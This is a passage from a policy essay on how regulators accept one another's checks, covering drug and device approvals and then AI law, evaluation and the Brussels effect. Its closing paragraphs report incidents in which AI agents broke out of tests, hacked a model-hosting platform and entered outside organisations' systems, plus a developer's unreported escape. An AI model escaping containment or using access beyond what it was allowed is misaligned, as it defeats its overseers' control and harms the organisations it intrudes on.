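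Japan has kept using the system. In March 2026 it gave conditional approval to the first two products made from induced pluripotent stem cells, which are adult cells returned to a state from which they can become almost any tissue. One of them, Amchepry, replaces brain cells lost in Parkinson's disease. The other, RiHeart, is a sheet of heart muscle cells for much the same patients as HeartSheet. Japan Today's *1st public insurance-covered iPS heart sheet surgery conducted in Japan* reports that symptoms eased in all eight trial patients and that treatment costs 53.2 million yen. The maker, Cuorips, hopes to treat 75 patients and has until 2033 to prove that RiHeart works. According to PMDA's *Report on the Deliberation Results* (2026), the treatment requires open-chest surgery and three immune-suppressing drugs for 90 days, so patients would bear a considerable burden even if it did nothing.

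### The case for selling early

Defenders of conditional approval say that people with failing hearts or damaged spines can't wait ten years for a perfect trial, and may reasonably accept a treatment that only might work. Small companies also tend to run out of money before phase 3, and early sales can keep a useful treatment in development. The British delegate at the 2016 symposium argued that cell therapies work so well that a few patients are enough to show it, but HeartSheet is a good reason to doubt that.

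Japan's system also produces evidence that ordinary sales don't, because companies must follow every patient. The deadline has had some effect too, since two of the three products that reached it left the market. South Korea's regulator has allowed more time. CorestemChemon's *Neuronata-R retains conditional approval in South Korea* (2026) announced in July that patients with motor neurone disease would keep access to a stem cell therapy first approved in 2014.

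But early sales make randomised trials, which provide the best evidence, harder to run. Few patients will join a trial in which they might receive a placebo if their doctor can give them the real product on public insurance. Both HeartSheet and Stemirac therefore relied on non-randomised comparisons with other patients. The public also pays for treatments that are still being tested. *Japan's Conditional/Time-Limited Early Approval System in Regenerative Medicine* (2025), written after the HeartSheet case, argues that the programme risks endorsing costly treatments of unclear benefit.

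Japan has kept the system but tightened it. Sleeboom-Faulkner notes that the regulator began asking for more evidence before granting conditional approval. In 2024 it approved Akuugo, a treatment for brain injury, but barred the company from shipping any until the company had shown that the commercial product matched the one in the trial, which took until December 2025. The government also introduced stricter pricing rules for conditionally approved products, according to Pharma Japan's *Japan Panel Says No to Full Approval of HeartSheet*. Paying less for unproven treatments seems sensible, since it gives companies a reason to finish gathering evidence.

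Companies still find conditional approval attractive. *創薬ベンチャーのリプロセル､世界初承認で変身なるか 神経疾患細胞薬申請の衝撃度をトップに直撃* (大西, 2026) reports that in June 2026 Reprocell applied for conditional approval of a cell therapy from the Taiwanese company Steminent for a rare brain disease.

### Competition for the first trials in people

Countries also compete to host phase 1 trials. In the United States, a company sends the FDA its laboratory and animal results and can begin after 30 days unless the agency objects. Under Australia's notification scheme, an ethics committee reviews the plan, and the company then only has to notify the national regulator, which does not assess the data. Some of the riskiest cell and gene treatments still need the regulator's approval. Many American start-ups run their first trials in Australia, partly for the light review and partly because small companies can claim a tax refund worth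 over 40% of their research costs there.

In China, hospital doctors can lead a trial of an unapproved cell therapy with approval from the hospital's own committees instead of the national drug regulator. Companies that supply the therapy can learn within months whether it seems to work, then decide whether to start the formal process. In September 2025 China also introduced a 30-working-day review for some company-run trials of innovative drugs, half the usual time.

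Western governments have responded mainly by trying to speed up their own systems. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed shorter deadlines for authorising trials that run in several EU countries. Britain's new clinical-trial rules took effect in April 2026, alongside a government target of 150 days for setting up a trial. In talks with industry about its fees, the FDA proposed terms that would favour companies whose first trials took place in the United States. None of these measures follows Australia in letting most first trials go ahead without review by the regulator.

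Whether quicker review puts volunteers at greater risk depends on what the regulator stops doing. Cutting a month that an application spends waiting removes no protection, but if the regulator stops checking the starting dose, someone else has to do that well. Full review does not guarantee safety either. National regulators had approved both a 2006 trial in London, where six healthy men suffered organ failure after receiving an experimental antibody, and a 2016 trial of another new drug in France, where a volunteer died.

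Such disasters are too rare for a country's clean record to show much. If a country had run 1,000 first trials without one, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as three in 1,000. A fair comparison of Australia with the United States would therefore need thousands of trials and have to allow for differences in the drugs that companies test in each country.

Future patients have some protection from a lax first trial, because a drug tested in Melbourne or Shanghai still needs the FDA's approval before anyone can sell it in America. The FDA can inspect foreign trial sites and reject data it doesn't trust, but by then the trial's volunteers have already taken the risk.

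### Clinics and special zones

Some patients travel abroad for treatments their own country doesn't allow. Nature Cell, a South Korean company, developed a stem cell therapy for Alzheimer's disease. In 2021, a partner clinic in Fukuoka, a short flight from Seoul, began offering it under Japan's law on clinics. South Korea has since allowed hospitals to charge for some unapproved cell treatments, and supporters of the change argued that Koreans were already going to Japan for them.

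Governments can also loosen rules within a single zone. The coastal zone near Tokyo that hosted the 2016 symposium advertised "deregulation", subsidies and easy access to hospital patients. In Próspera, a privately run zone in Honduras, a company has sold an experimental gene therapy to visitors who hope it will slow ageing.

Some American states are trying similar policies. Since 2025, Florida has let doctors treat joint problems, wounds and pain with some stem cell therapies that the FDA has not approved. Montana has created licences for centres offering drugs that have passed only phase 1 trials. Federal law still applies in both states, but *Evaluating the FDA regenerative medicine framework* concludes that the FDA alone can't fully protect the public from the rapidly growing market in unproven treatments.

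### Why undercutting worked here

In all these cases, trials or patients could easily move to a country with laxer rules. A company that wants to sell a heart valve to Americans must satisfy the FDA, but it can recruit its first 20 volunteers in Australia, and a patient with Alzheimer's disease can fly to Fukuoka for treatment. The evidence was also thin enough that people could disagree about whether the lax rules were doing harm. Japan took nearly nine years to reach a decision on HeartSheet, but it would have acted sooner if the product had killed a third of its patients within a month. A treatment that does little good for very sick people can stay on sale for a long time, because doctors expect many of these patients to get worse.

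Governments also had to believe that looser rules would benefit their countries. Japanese officials expected investment and exports, whereas the Thai scientists thought a reputation for strictness was worth more to their country. Japan did attract foreign companies, but they still needed approval from regulators elsewhere to sell there. By March 2024, no other country had approved HeartSheet.

Import checks protected other countries from the product itself, but they don't cover patients who return with the cells already in their spines. If something goes wrong, doctors at home have to treat the patient, and the home country's health system usually pays.

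## What does it take for one regulator to accept another's checks?

A regulator that distrusts foreign rules can repeat every check itself. This protects people at home, but it means two sets of inspectors examine the same machines in an Ohio drug factory that sells to Europe. A regulator that accepts foreign checks avoids the repeated work but also accepts the other regulator's mistakes. Medical regulators have tried many arrangements between these extremes, and some have worked much better than others.

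### Five ways to cooperate

From the weakest to the strongest, regulators can:

1. Share information. In the European Medicines Agency's OPEN scheme, regulators from countries such as Canada and Japan assess a drug at the same time as the agency and attend some of its meetings, but each does its own review.
2. Agree on common principles or technical requirements, as the ICH's members do. Each regulator still checks for itself whether a company has met them.
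3. Accept each other's test results or inspections. EU inspectors, for example, normally skip an American drug factory that the FDA has inspected.
4. Rely on another regulator's assessment. Australia's regulator can use a European assessment report to shorten its own review of a drug.
5. Accept the decision itself. Britain lets companies sell many medical devices that carry the EU's CE mark without a new British assessment, and MHRA, the British medicines and devices regulator, has consulted on doing so indefinitely.

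Under reliance, the home regulator can still reject a product. *Reliance into Action* stresses that a regulator that uses another's assessment remains accountable for the result, so if a drug harms Australians, officials in Canberra can't blame officials in Amsterdam. How much the home regulator checks for itself varies. *Harmonizing health* distinguishes an abridged review, which concentrates on local requirements, from a verification review, in which the regulator mostly confirms that the product meets set criteria, based on earlier approvals elsewhere.

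### The EU–US agreement on drug factories

In May 1998, the EU and the United States signed an agreement to accept some of each other's checks on six kinds of product, including telecoms equipment, pleasure boats, medical devices and medicines. Business leaders had lobbied for it with the motto "one standard, one test, accepted everywhere". The OECD's study of such agreements, *Contribution of mutual recognition to IRC*, reports that some estimates of the savings exceeded $1.5 billion.

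The part on medicines covered only factory inspections for good manufacturing practice, the rules on matters such as cleanliness, record-keeping and quality control. Each side still approved drugs for itself. Under FDA (1998), the rule that put the agreement into American law, the agency would normally endorse a European inspection report, but only if it had first found the inspectorate's system equivalent to its own.

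The FDA had three years to decide. Each of the EU's 15 member states at the time had its own laws and practices, and the FDA wanted to examine all 15 systems and to train and inspect alongside their officials. One FDA official said the agency had refused to compromise its mission of protecting health for "balance of trade purposes". The agency also complained that it had too little money for the work. According to *End of TTIP?*, an account in the trade publication GMP Compliance, the FDA eventually proposed limiting the agreement to some member states, and the EU refused. The American agreement on drug factories never came into operation, although Canada evaluated the same 15 systems in less time, which shows that the task was possible.

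The two sides tried again in May 2014, when the FDA and the European authorities began auditing each other's inspection systems, PharmTech reports. In June 2017 the European Commission confirmed that the FDA's inspections were equivalent to the EU's. On 1 November the FDA accepted eight European inspectorates, including those of France, Italy and the United Kingdom. It had never recognised another country's inspectorate before, according to EMA's *EU-US mutual recognition of inspections of medicines manufacturers enters operational phase*. It accepted the others in batches, reaching Germany only in June 2019 and Slovakia, the last, on 11 July.

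The FDA could now start with the inspectorates it already trusted, much as it had proposed years earlier. This time both sides had a target date of July 2019 for covering every member state, so starting with some countries did not mean permanently excluding the others. The audits gave the FDA direct evidence of how each inspectorate worked, which a treaty alone could not provide.

EMA's *Questions & Answers on the impact of Mutual Recognition Agreement* (2026) reports that importers no longer have to retest each batch of American-made human medicines on arrival in the EU if the manufacturer has already tested it in the United States. The agreement began to cover veterinary medicines in 2023, and by the end of May 2026 the FDA had assessed every EU authority responsible for them. Since October 2025, EU authorities have also been able to rely on FDA inspections in other countries, case by case.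 The agreement still excludes human vaccines, products made from blood plasma, and cell and gene therapies. Either side can still inspect a factory in the other's territory at any time.

Neither side had to change its standards for factories, and each can now send fewer inspectors abroad to enforce them.

### Why the device part failed

The 1998 agreement on devices would have let European testing bodies check devices against American rules, and American bodies check them against European rules. The bodies could audit any device maker's quality system, but could review only selected low- and medium-risk types of device.

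The device part could begin only when each side had listed a substantial number of acceptable bodies. FDA's *The US/EU Mutual Recognition Agreement* (2002), a progress report written with the European Commission, records that neither side was ready to list any when the three-year transition period ended in December 2001. They extended the transition by two years. The following year, the FDA confirmed that two European bodies met its criteria, and its inspectors carried out six audits with European auditors. At that pace it would have taken many years to build a working system, and by 2003 the device part was defunct.

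The OECD study attributes the failure largely to differences between the institutions. Trade officials negotiated the agreement, but the FDA, an independent regulator with a long tradition of doing its own checks, had to carry it out. The FDA did not want to give up that control, and the European side felt that repeated verification went against the spirit of the agreement. The FDA had to trust private testing bodies as well as other governments. Under the agreement, these bodies were supposed to apply American rules, so Europe's easier standard was not the obstacle. The FDA had to decide whether they would apply any standard strictly to a paying customer, and the later investigation with the fake hip implant suggests that its doubts were reasonable.

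The rest of the agreement did only a little better. Pelkmans and Correia de Brito (2015), in *Transatlantic MRAs*, calculate that it worked for about a fifth of the export flows it was meant to cover. It succeeded mainly where checks were light and companies had less need of it. For example, the EU soon let makers of telecoms equipment declare their own compliance, so American exporters hardly needed a recognised testing body at home.

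An agreement on ships' equipment was much easier because both sides already followed the rules of the International Maritime Organisation. In 2004 they agreed to accept each other's approvals for about 49 types of equipment. Pelkmans and Correia de Brito conclude that when two countries' rules are too far apart, the conditions for recognition become so restrictive that they defeat its purpose.

The United States may now try again with the United Kingdom. The MHRA says it and the FDA have committed to work towards mutual recognition for medical devices and diagnostic tests, but neither yet accepts the other's approvals under that commitment.

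### Britain's use of foreign drug approvals

After Britain left the EU, it had to decide how much of the work of the EU's much larger regulatory system to repeat. Since 1 January 2024, its international recognition procedure has let companies apply for a British medicine licence based on an approval from one of several foreign regulators, including those of the EU, the United States and Canada. Britain's medicines regulator, the MHRA, still makes its own decision, and the foreign regulators do not have to accept British approvals in return.

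Britain trusts foreign regulators most on the drugs they are least likely to get wrong. Simpler applications go through Route A, which has a target of 60 days. Route A excludes the first drug of a new class, cell therapies, drugs for rare diseases and drugs with only conditional approval elsewhere. These can go through Route B, where a target of 110 days gives the MHRA more time to review them.

*A Review of the UK's International Recognition Procedure*, by Wang, Zhang and Uddin, reports figures on the procedure's use that they obtained through a freedom of information request. By 1 May 2025, the MHRA had decided 456 applications, but these covered only 25 new active substances. Of the 14 that took Route B, 11 relied on the European agency and reached the EU market before the British one. The other three, two relying on the FDA and one on Canada's regulator, received British approval before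 EU approval.

Route B reviews of new substances took 184 days on average in that period, well over the target. The procedure has since become faster, with a median of 60 days for Route A and 109 for Route B in September 2026, according to MHRA (2026). But the median that month for new substances on the ordinary national route, with no foreign approval to rely on, was 86 days. The two groups of drugs may differ, and one month is a small sample, but relying on foreign work doesn't necessarily seem to bring a faster decision, though it can still free assessors for other applications.

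Pink Sheet's *UK's International Recognition Procedure* quotes an MHRA spokesperson as saying that companies can expect faster British approval when they rely on a European decision than on an American or Canadian one, because EU requirements are closer to Britain's. Similar rules also made acceptance easier for the ships' equipment.

Reliance could also spread a bad decision. Suppose regulator A approves a drug after a careless review, B approves it because A did, and C approves it because B did. The drug then has three approvals, but only one regulator has examined the evidence. To prevent this, Britain refuses any foreign approval that itself depended on reliance or recognition and requires the original regulator to have done its own full review, according to MHRA's *International recognition procedure*. But conditional approvals can still support an application, so a foreign government's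 decision to accept early evidence can make it easier for the same drug to reach British patients.

### Reviewing cancer drugs together

Regulators can also work on an application at the same time. In Project Orbis, which the FDA started with Australia and Canada in May 2019, the FDA shares its reviews of promising cancer drugs with other regulators, but each country decides for itself. Brazil, Israel, Singapore, Switzerland and the United Kingdom have since joined.

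Skerritt, Mayer and Francer (2025), in *Strengthening the Use of International Collaborative Regulatory Assessments and Regulatory Alignment*, count 101 cancer medicines that the FDA had approved through Orbis by early September 2024, most of them for new uses of existing drugs. At least one other country had approved 88 of the 101. After applying in the United States, companies using Orbis applied in Australia a median of 395 days sooner than companies with other cancer drugs, and in Canada 165 days sooner. The reviews were 77 days shorter in Canada but 23 days longer in Australia, so much of the benefit came from companies applying earlier.

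The Access Consortium had a similar effect. Its members, Australia, Britain, Canada, Singapore and Switzerland, divide up the sections of an application and check each other's work. This cut Australia's review by only 27 days, but led companies to apply there about a year sooner. Two of the three people who compiled these figures work for the drug company Eli Lilly. In addition, Orbis accepts only drugs that qualify for the FDA's priority review, which companies might have hurried to sell everywhere anyway.

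"Joint review" usually involves less cooperation than the name suggests. Partner regulators can attend the FDA's review meetings if the company applies to them before the FDA approves the drug. In the most common type of Orbis application, the company applies abroad only after the FDA has decided, so the partners receive information but take no part in the review.

Patients in some countries seem to get medicines sooner. Gassanova, Leong and Macaulay (2025) found in *Global Collaboration Post-Brexit* that Britain had approved 21 products through Orbis or the Access Consortium by November 2023, on average 54 days before the EU.

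### Common principles for medical AI

Regulators of AI-enabled medical devices can agree closely on principles and still make separate decisions. In October 2021, the FDA, Health Canada and the MHRA published ten guiding principles for machine learning in devices. For example, developers should train software on data that represent the intended patients, keep training data separate from test data, and monitor the software once hospitals use it. In January 2025, the International Medical Device Regulators Forum, whose members also include the EU, Japan and China, published its own version of the principles.

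None of this requires one regulator to accept a device another has approved. Two regulators can agree that test data should represent the intended patients but disagree about whether 300 scans from two hospitals are enough. The principles probably still save developers some work, because a company can plan one study with all of these regulators in mind.

Software creates an extra difficulty because developers keep changing it. Approving this year's version gives little assurance about next year's, and a new review for every update would delay improvements. The FDA therefore approves some changes in advance. Suppose a company sells software that finds signs of stroke in brain scans. The approved plan might allow the company to retrain the software every three months and release each new version without a new application, provided that it catches at least 92% of the strokes in a fixed set of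 test scans. Adding tumour detection would fall outside the plan and need a new review.

Congress gave the FDA explicit power to approve such plans in 2022, and the American, Canadian and British regulators published five shared principles for them the following year. Similarly, under the EU's AI Act, changes that a provider planned and documented at the first assessment don't count as substantial modifications, so they don't require a new assessment. But EU device law has its own tests for which changes a notified body must review, so the same update to the stroke software might reach American hospitals at once but have to wait for approval in Europe.

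In the EU, AI software that needs a notified body's approval under medical device law is also high-risk under the AI Act. The Act lets the maker combine the paperwork and have one notified body check both sets of requirements. The Act's duties for devices haven't started yet, so the notified body applies only device law. The Commission's proposed revision of device law would stop most of the Act's high-risk requirements from applying directly to devices and let the Commission add requirements through device law instead. Companies would have one main set of rules, but how much protection patients lost would depend on what the Commission added.

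The EU and the United States have agreed on principles for drugs as well. EMA's *Guiding principles of good AI practice in drug development* (2026) sets out ten principles for AI that produces or analyses evidence about a medicine, for instance by predicting whether a compound is toxic. Companies should define exactly what they use the AI for, document where its data came from, test it in proportion to the risk, and check later whether its performance has changed. The document presents these principles as a foundation for good practice and contains no pass marks. If a company replaces an animal test with a computer prediction, the European agency and the FDA will each decide whether the prediction is good enough.

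### What could AI regulators accept from each other?

AI law already contains several openings for cooperation, though most have not been used.

| Mechanism | What one side would accept | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Article 39 of the AI Act | Assessments by testing bodies outside the EU | On paper; needs an agreement with the other country |
| Equivalence clauses in California and New York | Compliance with a federal rule in place of a state one | On paper; no binding federal counterpart |
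| Joint testing by national AI institutes | Nothing formally; institutes share methods and results | In practice, without legal effect |
| International technical standards | Certificates about how a company manages AI | In practice, but they don't show that a model is safe |

Article 39 lets a testing body outside the EU do the work of a notified body if its country has an agreement with the EU and the body meets the same or equivalent requirements. No such agreement for AI appears to be in force. The design closely resembles the failed device part of the 1998 agreement, since foreign bodies would check products against EU rules and the EU would have to trust them. Article 39 would also cover few assessments, because the Act requires so few outside ones. A frontier model developer could not use it to replace the AI Office's supervision with an American evaluation.

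The equivalence clauses operate between the state and federal governments in the United States. Phillips-Robins and Singer (2026) explain in *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California on Frontier AI* that New York can designate a federal rule or standard as equivalent to its own transparency requirements, which lets companies comply with the state law by meeting the federal one. New York took the idea from California, whose clause concerns reports of safety incidents. The federal standard need not be binding, so guidance from a federal agency might be enough. But the federal government has so far relied mostly on voluntary arrangements, and New York's law doesn't take effect until 1 January 2027. The clauses also refer only to federal standards, so neither state could use them to accept compliance with the EU's code of practice.

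National AI institutes have gone further in practice by testing models together. Late in 2024, the American and British institutes jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release. In November of that year, nine countries and the EU launched a network of institutes, which has since changed its name to emphasise measurement over safety. Its members have run joint tests of the same models, including in different languages and on tasks where the AI acts as an agent, mainly to compare methods. A good result in one of these tests doesn't release a developer from any duty in any country.

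International standards could make formal recognition easier, as they did for ships' equipment. EU product law often sets only the objectives and leaves the technical detail to standards bodies, and a company that follows the European standard is presumed to comply with the law. European standards often draw on international ones, according to the OECD study. If European AI standards did too, a company in Seoul could prepare much of the evidence it needs for EU regulators by following a standard that Korea also used.

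The best-known international AI standard, ISO/IEC 42001, was published in 2023 and sets out how an organisation should manage AI, for example by assigning responsibilities and assessing risks. Auditors can certify companies against it, and their certificates can be accepted abroad because the national bodies that accredit auditors recognise one another through international networks. However, a company could follow every procedure and still build a dangerous model. European standards bodies are writing separate standards for the AI Act that focus more on the health, safety and rights of the people a system affects. Delays to these standards were one reason for postponing the Act's duties for high-risk systems.

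### Would another country get the same test result?

A regulator will accept a foreign evaluation only if it expects its own experts would have found much the same thing. With AI models, small differences in method can change the result a great deal. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of completing a dangerous hacking task on each attempt. A laboratory that lets the model try each task once will report a success rate of about 10%. Another that allows ten independent attempts at each task and counts any success will report about 65% (1 − 0.9¹⁰). Both numbers are correct, but they could lead two governments to disagree about whether the model is safe.

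Two laboratories can also get different results by chance. If each gave that model 100 such tasks with one attempt at each, either could easily report anything from 4% to 16%. More tasks would narrow that range but wouldn't remove differences in the instructions, the tools the model can use or the time it has. The laboratories might also have tested different versions of the model, or one might have tested it with its safety filters switched off.

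Institutes can solve part of this by agreeing on a method and recording every setting, and joint exercises are a sensible way to find out which settings matter. Secrecy is a harder problem. Evaluators often keep test questions private so that developers can't train models on them, and a detailed test about biological weapons may be dangerous to share. A foreign regulator would then have to accept a result without seeing the questions.

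The drug-factory agreement suggests a way around this. American and European regulators audited each other's inspectorates, watched how they worked and kept the right to inspect factories themselves. They never had to show that their inspectors would write identical reports on every factory. AI institutes could similarly audit each other's staff, methods and access to models, then accept results from those they trusted while keeping the right to run their own tests. This would take years of work and confidential access to the companies' models, and some institutes now have that access only with the companies' consent.

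Regulators can trust the same test result and still reach different decisions. The FDA and the European Medicines Agency sometimes review the same trial and disagree about whether a drug works. Similarly, two governments could agree that an AI model completes 12 of 40 hacking tasks but disagree about whether it should be released. AI regulators could therefore accept each other's test results long before they accept each other's decisions.

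Governments have made few formal decisions about frontier models that others could accept. Phillips-Robins and Singer point out that neither California's law nor New York's specifies how officials should analyse the incidents developers report, or the companies' reports on models they use internally. Another government could ask for copies of those reports, but might find no official assessment to rely on.

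## Has the EU AI Act become a world standard?

Many EU politicians hoped the AI Act would lead governments to adopt the same rules, which would reduce their need to accept one another's checks. In 2019 Ursula von der Leyen and Angela Merkel called for an AI law like the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU privacy law that companies and governments around the world had followed. So far, other governments have borrowed the Act's categories more readily than its duties. It is too early to say how much companies have changed their products outside Europe, because the duties for high-risk systems don't begin until December 2027.

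### Three predictions

Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, worked from the Commission's draft and expected both kinds of Brussels effect for parts of the Act. Their argument about companies depends on how early in development a product has to change. Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants, and EU law requires it to log how each ranking came about, which has to be built in from the start. To sell a version without logging in Brazil, the company would have to maintain two programs and test every update twice, so it will probably sell the logging version in both places.

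They thought this most likely for medical devices, some worker-management software and some legal technology, and less likely for credit scoring and government uses, where markets are more regional. High-risk systems made up an estimated 5–15% of the EU's AI market, so most AI products would have stayed the same even if every high-risk system had followed EU rules worldwide.

They also expected other governments to copy parts of the Act, and China to copy more than the United States. That hasn't clearly happened. China has kept writing separate regulations for each kind of service. Colorado's 2024 law originally put duties on the developers and deployers of "high-risk" systems, much as the Act does, though the state has since narrowed it.

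In Brookings' *The EU AI Act will have global impact*, Alex Engler expected the Act to have a more limited influence outside the EU. Engler agreed that makers of machinery or medical devices would often follow EU rules everywhere, because running two production lines is expensive. But foreign companies and governments would help write the technical standards, so the EU would not set the rules alone. For software, Engler thought the outcome would depend on how connected a service is. LinkedIn's recommendation systems learn from one worldwide network of users, so splitting them by country would be hard. But a developer that builds a separate hiring model for each client can follow the Act only for its EU clients. Engler also expected websites everywhere to tell visitors when they were talking to a chatbot, since adding a notice costs almost nothing.

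Only the prediction about chatbots concerns a duty that is already in force. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), chatbots have had to identify themselves since 2 August 2026, and more than 180 organisations have signed a code on marking AI-generated content. Even if notices appeared worldwide, the EU wouldn't be the only cause, because China and South Korea also require labels on AI content.

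Almada and Radu (2024), in *The Brussels Side-Effect*, thought the Act would probably spread and worried about the result. The EU can pass laws only in areas where its member states have given it power, and protecting fundamental rights is not, on its own, one of them. It therefore wrote the Act as a product-safety law, under its power to regulate the single market. Product-safety law treats risk as the probability of a harm multiplied by its severity. That works for a lift that might fall, but less well for discrimination or surveillance. Suppose 30 employers use the same hiring tool, which wrongly marks down people with gaps in their careers. Each employer turns away one applicant it might have hired, which looks like a small harm, but the same person may have been rejected by all 30.

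Almada and Radu also objected that companies and the private bodies that write technical standards would decide what the Act's abstract requirements mean in practice. A country that copies the Act adopts a design the EU chose partly because of limits on its own powers. Most countries don't have those limits and could protect rights directly.

### Companies that mention the Act

In July 2026 the Thomson Reuters Foundation published an analysis of what 2,973 companies around the world disclose about their use of AI. Of the companies that cited the Act, 47% were headquartered outside the EU (Hajdari, *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules*). The foundation called this evidence of a Brussels effect.

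The 47% is a share of only about 205 companies. Only 13% of the companies in the sample, or about 390, had a formal AI governance framework, and 53% of those cited the Act. Roughly 96 of the companies that cited it had headquarters outside the EU, which is about 3% of the whole sample. About 34 of those 96 (35%) were American. The foundation says that the effect "is not yet broad-based".

The Act can also bind companies headquartered outside the EU. Many of the non-EU companies in Hajdari's article probably have a legal obligation to follow it, since the American group consists largely of technology and healthcare firms that do a lot of business in Europe, although the article describes them as having none. Privacy Laws & Business' *EU AI Act* distinguishes the Act's legal reach over foreign companies from other kinds of influence, such as foreign legislatures copying it. An American firm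 that follows the Act for its German customers is obeying a law that binds it. It would be an example of a de facto Brussels effect only if it treated its American customers the same way, and the disclosures don't show whether it does.

Citing a law is also much easier than changing a product: a bank can mention the Act in its annual report without touching its software. Only 12.4% of all the companies in the study had a policy requiring a person to review individual AI decisions, and nearly half of those hadn't worked out how to do it. Thomson Reuters reports from the same data that 72% carried out no AI impact assessments. Even among the companies most engaged with the Act, fewer than one in four checked whether their AI could harm employees' rights. Companies that cite the Act do better on basics such as board oversight, but companies with large compliance departments probably would anyway.

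*Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?*, an opinion article in The Brussels Times, points out that some American companies have responded to earlier EU digital rules by redesigning only their European services. A more convincing study would compare the logs, documentation and controls for human reviewers in the same hiring tool bought in Frankfurt and São Paulo, ideally both before and after December 2027.

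The rules for general-purpose models could spread more easily. Once a developer publishes a summary of its training data for the EU, anyone in the world can read it. Developers usually train a model once for all their markets, so any change they make to the training after a risk assessment reaches every customer. But a developer can switch on filters and notices for European users alone.

*EU rules on AI models become enforceable* (Euronews, 2026) reports that most leading Western developers signed the EU's code of practice for these models, but Meta did not. Several signatories were already testing for severe risks before the code existed, so their signatures don't show that the EU changed what they do. Neither signatures nor statements in annual reports show that any developer changed a model worldwide because of the Act.

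### Borrowed labels and borrowed duties

Laws with similar headings can require very different things, so it's easy to overestimate how much governments have copied the EU AI Act. The table compares the Act with South Korea's law and the AI bill that Brazil's Senate passed in December 2024.

| | EU AI Act | South Korea's AI Basic Act | Brazilian Senate's bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banned uses | Nine | None | Several, including some social scoring by public authorities |
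| Name for sensitive uses | High-risk | High-impact | High-risk |
| Check on sensitive uses | Conformity assessment before sale, mostly by the provider | Risk management and human oversight, but no compulsory conformity assessment | Algorithmic impact assessment |
| Rights of people affected | Explanation of some decisions | Explanation where reasonably possible | Explanation, challenge and human review |
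| Highest fine | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover | 30 million won (roughly $20,000) | 50 million reais (roughly $9 million) per violation |

South Korea adopted the EU's idea of a list of sensitive uses, and both lists include hiring, lending and healthcare. But South Korea left out the EU's bans and compulsory assessment. A company that already meets the EU's requirements would probably need little extra work to meet South Korea's, but one that meets only South Korea's would still have a lot to do before selling in Europe.

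Brazil's senators went further than the EU in some respects. Their bill would let people contest an automated decision and ask for a human to review it, and it would make AI developers pay copyright holders for training on their work. The Act's copyright duties don't include a right to payment. The bill suggests that a country can borrow the Act's structure and still protect rights more directly. Almada and Radu feared that copying the Act would discourage such protection.

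Vietnam's AI law, passed in December 2025, borrows more of the EU Act's rules. It sorts systems into three levels of risk and requires a conformity assessment for those in the highest.

Similar lists are weak evidence of copying, because any government that worries about automated decisions will think of jobs and loans. Thalidomide likewise gave every government the same reason to check new drugs. Conformity assessment is better evidence, because it comes from European product law and a government writing rules from scratch would be less likely to choose it. By that measure, Vietnam has copied more of the Act than South Korea has.

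### The burden on poorer countries

Copying the Act's duties as well as its labels can be expensive for a country with few specialists. The EU itself has trouble finding enough. In the European Commission's AI Office, 40 of the 140 staff work on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the organisation Pour Demain that judged the office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people by 2030 for supervising general-purpose models alone. A poorer country that copied the Act would need people with similar skills, and would have to compete for them with the companies it was regulating.

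Foreign companies may also skip a small market if the separate assessment it requires costs more than they expect to earn there, and schools or hospitals in that country would then go without the product. Local start-ups would face the same cost and couldn't avoid it by selling elsewhere.

Poorer countries should still have rules, since people there may have fewer ways to get compensation when something goes wrong. A government could accept a company's EU assessment, much as Britain uses European drug reviews, and have its own officials focus on local questions, such as whether a medical chatbot gives safe answers in the country's main languages. But providers will carry out most EU assessments of high-risk systems themselves, so the government would often be relying on the company's own claims.

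### Learning from one another

Crum thinks the search for a single world standard misdescribes how governments are behaving, and that experimentalist governance, a theory developed by Charles Sabel and Jonathan Zeitlin, describes it better. In this theory, several governments face the same problem and none knows what will work, so each tries its own rules, watches the others and copies whatever seems useful. Their rules may grow alike over time, or they may stay different because the countries' circumstances differ. On this view, the EU is one participant among several and may learn as much from the others as they learn from it.

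Crum argues that AI suits this account better than data protection did. Governments already had long experience with privacy law when the EU wrote the GDPR. AI raises less familiar problems, and much of the Act sets out procedures whose content regulators will have to fill in later. Companies may also welcome some regulation of AI, because they can't win customers' trust on their own. Political support for a single standard has been weak. At a Paris summit in February 2025, China and every EU country supported a joint statement on AI, but the United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign it.

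The South Korean and Brazilian texts fit Crum's description, since both countries took some of the Act and changed or dropped the rest. But governments can learn from a law only once it has results. When Hungary copied Germany's limits on heavy metals in rivers, it could find out how much metal German factories were releasing. No one can yet find out whether the Act's high-risk duties reduce discrimination in hiring, because those duties haven't begun to apply. Governments have so far copied the plan without being able to see how it works in practice. Crum's theory would look stronger if the EU later changed its own law because a rule had worked in South Korea or Brazil.

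### Enforcement against foreign developers

Foreign governments are more likely to copy the Act if they see the EU enforce it against the largest companies, most of which are American. Since August the AI Office has been able to demand information, impose fines, and restrict a model's sale in the EU or have the model withdrawn. Providers outside the EU must appoint a representative inside it. The Next Web quotes Elisabetta Righini, a partner at the law firm Sidley Austin, as saying that refusing an information request or blocking an evaluation "is finable on its own".

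These powers could make a practical difference. The EU asked Anthropic for access to its Mythos model for months before the company agreed in June, and the office could not yet compel it to. But the European Commission describes technical dialogues with companies as its "first tool of choice", so fines may be rare.

The office's first formal step was to send information requests to more than 30 AI companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, according to a late August report, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026). The requests covered security, outside testing and the monitoring of models in use. They followed several accidents in which AI agents broke out of tests. An OpenAI agent had hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model had gained access to three outside organisations. *Europe Says Its AI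 Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) adds that a Google model entered the systems of three companies, and that OpenAI had failed to file a report the Act required about an earlier escape in May.

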